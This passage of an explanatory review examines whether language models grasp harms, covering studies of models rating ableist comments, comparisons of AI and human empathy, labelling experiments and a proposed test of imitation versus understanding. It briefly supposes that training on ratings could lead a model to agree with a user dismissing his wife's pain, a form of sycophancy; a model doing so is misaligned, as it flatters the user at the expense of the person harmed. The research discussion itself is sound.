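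The effect didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, though the researchers tested that only for race and gender. It shrank but didn't disappear when they replaced a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. This suggests that the models had learned something from insiders' writing too, but that the label led them to draw mostly on what outsiders had written.

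Wang and colleagues also found that models' answers vary less within a group than real people's do. They attribute this to the training penalty, which favors likely words, but that can't be the whole explanation. The penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so if one blind writer in ten says something unusual, the best-scoring model should produce it a tenth of the time. Training on human ratings may narrow the answers further, since raters could keep choosing the same safe kind of reply, though Wang and colleagues don't claim this.

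A model doesn't have to speak as a blind man to comfort him. But if it draws on the same descriptions by sighted people, it may offer sympathy for his blindness when he is actually angry about his landlord. Doctors make a similar mistake when they assume that disabled patients have bad lives.

### Recognising insults to disabled people

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared models with people who suffer a harm. They collected 200 comments, mostly from social media. Of these, 175 were ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, and 25 were not. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models of the time rate each comment from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. The table gives the average ratings.

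| Who rated | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Phutane and colleagues emphasise that most of the models underrated toxicity, but three of the four models gave toxicity ratings closer to disabled people's average than non-disabled people did. The non-disabled raters could all be insulted, and any of them could become disabled. If being vulnerable to a harm greatly helped people judge it, they should have come closer to that average than models that had learned about the harm only from text.

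Models' average ratings can match people's even when their ratings of individual comments differ. The models' toxicity ratings of the ableist comments had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.51 with disabled people's. Some of the disagreement is noise, because only six or seven disabled people rated each comment, but the models also consistently underrated the toxicity of comments that sounded friendly. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity rating of 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

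The models rated the comments as more ableist than toxic, whereas disabled people rated them about equally ableist and toxic. The models may have detected the prejudice but given it too little weight, or they may have used a different meaning of "toxic", since the researchers defined both words for the human raters but not for the models. A model that interpreted "toxic" as "rude" would have given a polite insult a low toxicity score even if it could predict how much the insult hurt.

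Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations. They liked the short ones for being concise but found many of them generic, clinical and judgmental. One comment was that blind people can't have migraines that light makes worse. Claude's explanation, that this misunderstands disability, could apply to almost any comment in the set. A disabled participant pointed out that many people who are legally blind still have some sight.

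### Why models get harms wrong

Of these mistakes, only the ones that come from missing or one-sided testimony bear on whether someone can learn about harm from other people's words. A model that reasons badly would also make mistakes about harms it had suffered.

Claude and Llama gave high ableism ratings, 6.6 and 6.0, to a comment saying that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and hurts them. Disabled people rated it 1.33 because its writer was defending people with dwarfism. That is clear from the comment alone, so the most likely cause of the models' high ratings is weak reasoning, in which they gave more weight to the presence of the slur than to how the writer used it.

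The migraine comment is less clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost certainly learned that many blind people have some sight, and would probably have confirmed this if asked, but didn't mention it. This looks like the weakness that Chlapanis and colleagues found. Brevity may also explain the omission, since the researchers had asked for a short rationale, and Claude's averaged 17 words, compared with 35 for disabled participants.

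The friendly insult about autism is the harm most likely to be described mainly by the people who cause it, since they think of their remarks as compliments and many of them write online. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) notes that harms of this kind often come from assumptions embedded in everyday text. If a model has read far more relatives praising the gifts of autism than autistic adults who are tired of hearing about them, its rating of such a remark will lean towards the relatives' view. Where sufferers had no word for a harm, as in Carmita Wood's case, the record may contain no complaint at all.

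Training on ratings could produce errors that look like those learned from text. Llama began many of its explanations by saying that a comment might be well intentioned, which angered disabled participants. It may have learned this from text, or from raters who preferred tactful replies. In a conversation, training on such ratings could also lead a model to agree with a user who insists that his wife is making a fuss about her pain.

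Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

- If a model corrects its rating after reading what several autistic adults think of the remark, it probably lacked their testimony or wasn't using it.
- If its rating drops when the user mentions that he made the remark himself, it is trying to please him.
- If it still fails with all the relevant facts in front of it and nobody to please, the trouble is probably its reasoning.

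A model may also describe a harm correctly and go on with the task that causes it, but that is a failure of motive.

### Comfort from a machine

People who receive or read a model's sympathetic replies often like them. Researchers have measured this far more often than whether the replies are accurate or helpful. A well-liked reply may be neither, and an accurate one may not help. Suppose a violinist writes that chemotherapy has numbed her fingers, that she has stopped playing, and that she is fine. A long reply praising her courage might earn a high rating. A reply asking whether her doctor knows, because a lower dose might save her hands, would be more accurate, but it would help her only if she then told the doctor and the doctor acted.

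The best-known result comes from *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), which compared replies from GPT-4 and from people to ten short first-person accounts of experiences, written for the study. In the last two of the four experiments, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Altogether, 556 participants read pairs of replies, rated how compassionate each was and chose the better one. On average, they rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when they knew which replies came from a machine.

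This doesn't show that GPT-4 would do better on a crisis line. Half of the accounts described good experiences. Only five volunteers supplied replies, and they did so in writing, though they were trained for telephone calls. None of the raters was in the situation described. The scales also favor replies that put sympathy into words. In the fourth experiment, participants rated how far a reply expressed understanding, validation and care, partly by whether it paraphrased the experience. These ratings partly explained GPT-4's advantage. A volunteer who asks one short question and then stays silent, knowing that the caller needs this, would score badly on such a scale.

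Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe a study that gets closer to the person concerned, because its participants received the replies themselves. Participants generally felt better heard by the AI than by humans when the replies were unlabeled, but equally well heard by both when accurate labels showed who had written them.

According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), three models judged the nuances of empathy in text conversations almost as well as experts in empathic communication, and much better than ordinary people. Because the experts' judgement was the standard, the result shows that models can recognise what experts regard as a good reply. The people in the conversations might have judged differently, as disabled people did about comments that others thought kind.

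Good results could also come from availability rather than understanding. Desmond Ong, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, notes that he can text an AI at 2 a.m. and it is "never tired". A lonely person might benefit more from a mediocre listener who is always available than from a perceptive friend who isn't. To learn whether models help people in crisis, researchers would have to follow those people and record whether they felt better a month later, sought treatment or came to harm.

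### The same words from a person

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received AI-written replies. The researchers varied only the label, telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading it. Participants in this group who suspected that the person had used AI rated the reply lower, though nobody had suggested this.

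This result and the crisis-line study, where participants preferred GPT-4's replies even with labels, can both hold if models write replies that people like better and people discount them somewhat on learning where they come from. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared a machine's words with a person's, while Rubin and colleagues compared the same words under two labels. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong and colleagues, finds both effects across the research, and adds that people still tend to prefer human empathy.

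People tend to prefer empathy from a human to empathy from AI, but not overwhelmingly. *The AI empathy paradox*, a post on Michael Inzlicht's website, reports four studies by Joshua Wenger's team, published in January 2026, in which participants chose whether a person or ChatGPT would reply to them. Between 57% and 62% chose the person, but participants then rated the AI replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, on work by Rubin and colleagues, reports that people would rather have a slow reply from a human than a fast one from a machine. In interviews for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026), 26 of 36 transplant patients and people supporting them presumed that only humans have empathy.

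As Sparrow would expect, the labelling experiments give some support to the idea that comfort depends on who offers it. The loss came mainly from replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People apparently mind it less when a machine claims to understand them than when it claims to share their feelings.

But it isn't clear that people want a helper who can be hurt as they can. From the label "human", readers can also infer that somebody spent time on the reply that could have gone to something else. The drop in ratings when participants suspected that a person had used AI fits this explanation well, because that person was just as vulnerable but had made less effort. To separate vulnerability from effort, researchers could attribute the same reply to someone who has been through the same loss, someone who hasn't, and someone who spent only ten seconds on it.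 If effort matters more than experience, people want somebody to take trouble over them, and a being that could not be harmed might be able to do that.

### Imitation or understanding

A model that responds well to familiar harms might just be repeating what people usually write about them. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes their plan for testing moral competence, which it defines as the ability to identify and evaluate what matters morally in a situation and reach a fitting judgement. A correct answer is poor evidence of this ability if the answer was already in the training text.

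A language model's training data could easily have included some of the insults in Phutane's study together with complaints about them. She and her colleagues found many of the comments they used by searching social media for posts in which disabled people called something offensive.

Haas and colleagues also argue that a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, because moral judgements involve many considerations at once, some of them irrelevant. They add that the same model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks, depending on how the user words the question. Freire and colleagues report that models sometimes fail to recognise that a situation violates human values.

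In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which Freire and colleagues retell, a very clever octopus taps the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and starts to impersonate one of the two. Its imitation works for small talk but fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it can't observe. Suppose the other person writes that an unfamiliar animal has bitten her and her foot is going numb. The octopus has seen no messages like this, but a doctor who had never seen the animal would start by asking whether the numbness is spreading. If the octopus had read enough about other bites to ask the same question, it would be odd to call that mere imitation.

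A model's failure is just as hard to interpret, because more testimony may correct it. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on people's ratings of how they experience things through the senses and the body. They then compared how the model and people grouped other English words. The training raised the correlation between the two from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also raised the correlation for groupings by bodily movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

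A gap that looks like the result of having no body can shrink a great deal when people supply the missing information, and some of the improvement extends to things nobody described. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on similar information written as questions and answers, its ratings improved very little. Part of what the model had learned was how to do one kind of task. A doctor who had learned what numbness is like should be able to use that knowledge both to give a rating and to recognize numbness in a patient.

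To tell imitation from understanding, researchers need to test a model on a harm that is absent from its training text. Suppose a new implant for back pain causes a strange sensation that nobody has written about. Researchers interview 60 patients who have the implant. They give 30 of the interviews to a model and to doctors who have never had the implant. The other 30 patients keep diaries and rate how bad each week was.

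The model and the doctors would then read ordinary clinic notes about the diary-keepers and write a plan for each, with no hint that anything is wrong. The researchers would count how many of the patients' real troubles each plan covered. The model and the doctors would also judge which of two weeks had been worse for a patient. Some versions of the notes would change a detail that matters, such as the patient's job, and others a detail that doesn't, such as her name. In some, a relative would call the patient a complainer, to test whether the model defers to the relative. The model would also do both tasks once without the interviews.

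| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The model does well on familiar conditions but badly on the implant, even with the interviews | Its earlier success was mostly imitation |
| It does badly without the interviews and as well as the doctors with them | Its failures came from missing testimony |
| The interviews help it only with patients much like those interviewed | It matches cases without seeing why the harm matters |
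| It rates weeks well but misses troubles in the notes | It has the knowledge but doesn't use it unprompted |
| The interviews help it, but the doctors still do better | The doctors draw on pains of their own, or reason better |

The last result would need a further check, because the doctors might simply be better at learning from reports. The researchers could give the model and the doctors a task of the same form but unrelated to harm, such as predicting from 30 engineers' reports when an implant's battery will fail. If the doctors were better at judging the patients' suffering but not at the other task, that would be some of the best evidence yet that having been hurt helps people understand harm, because the model would have had the same testimony.
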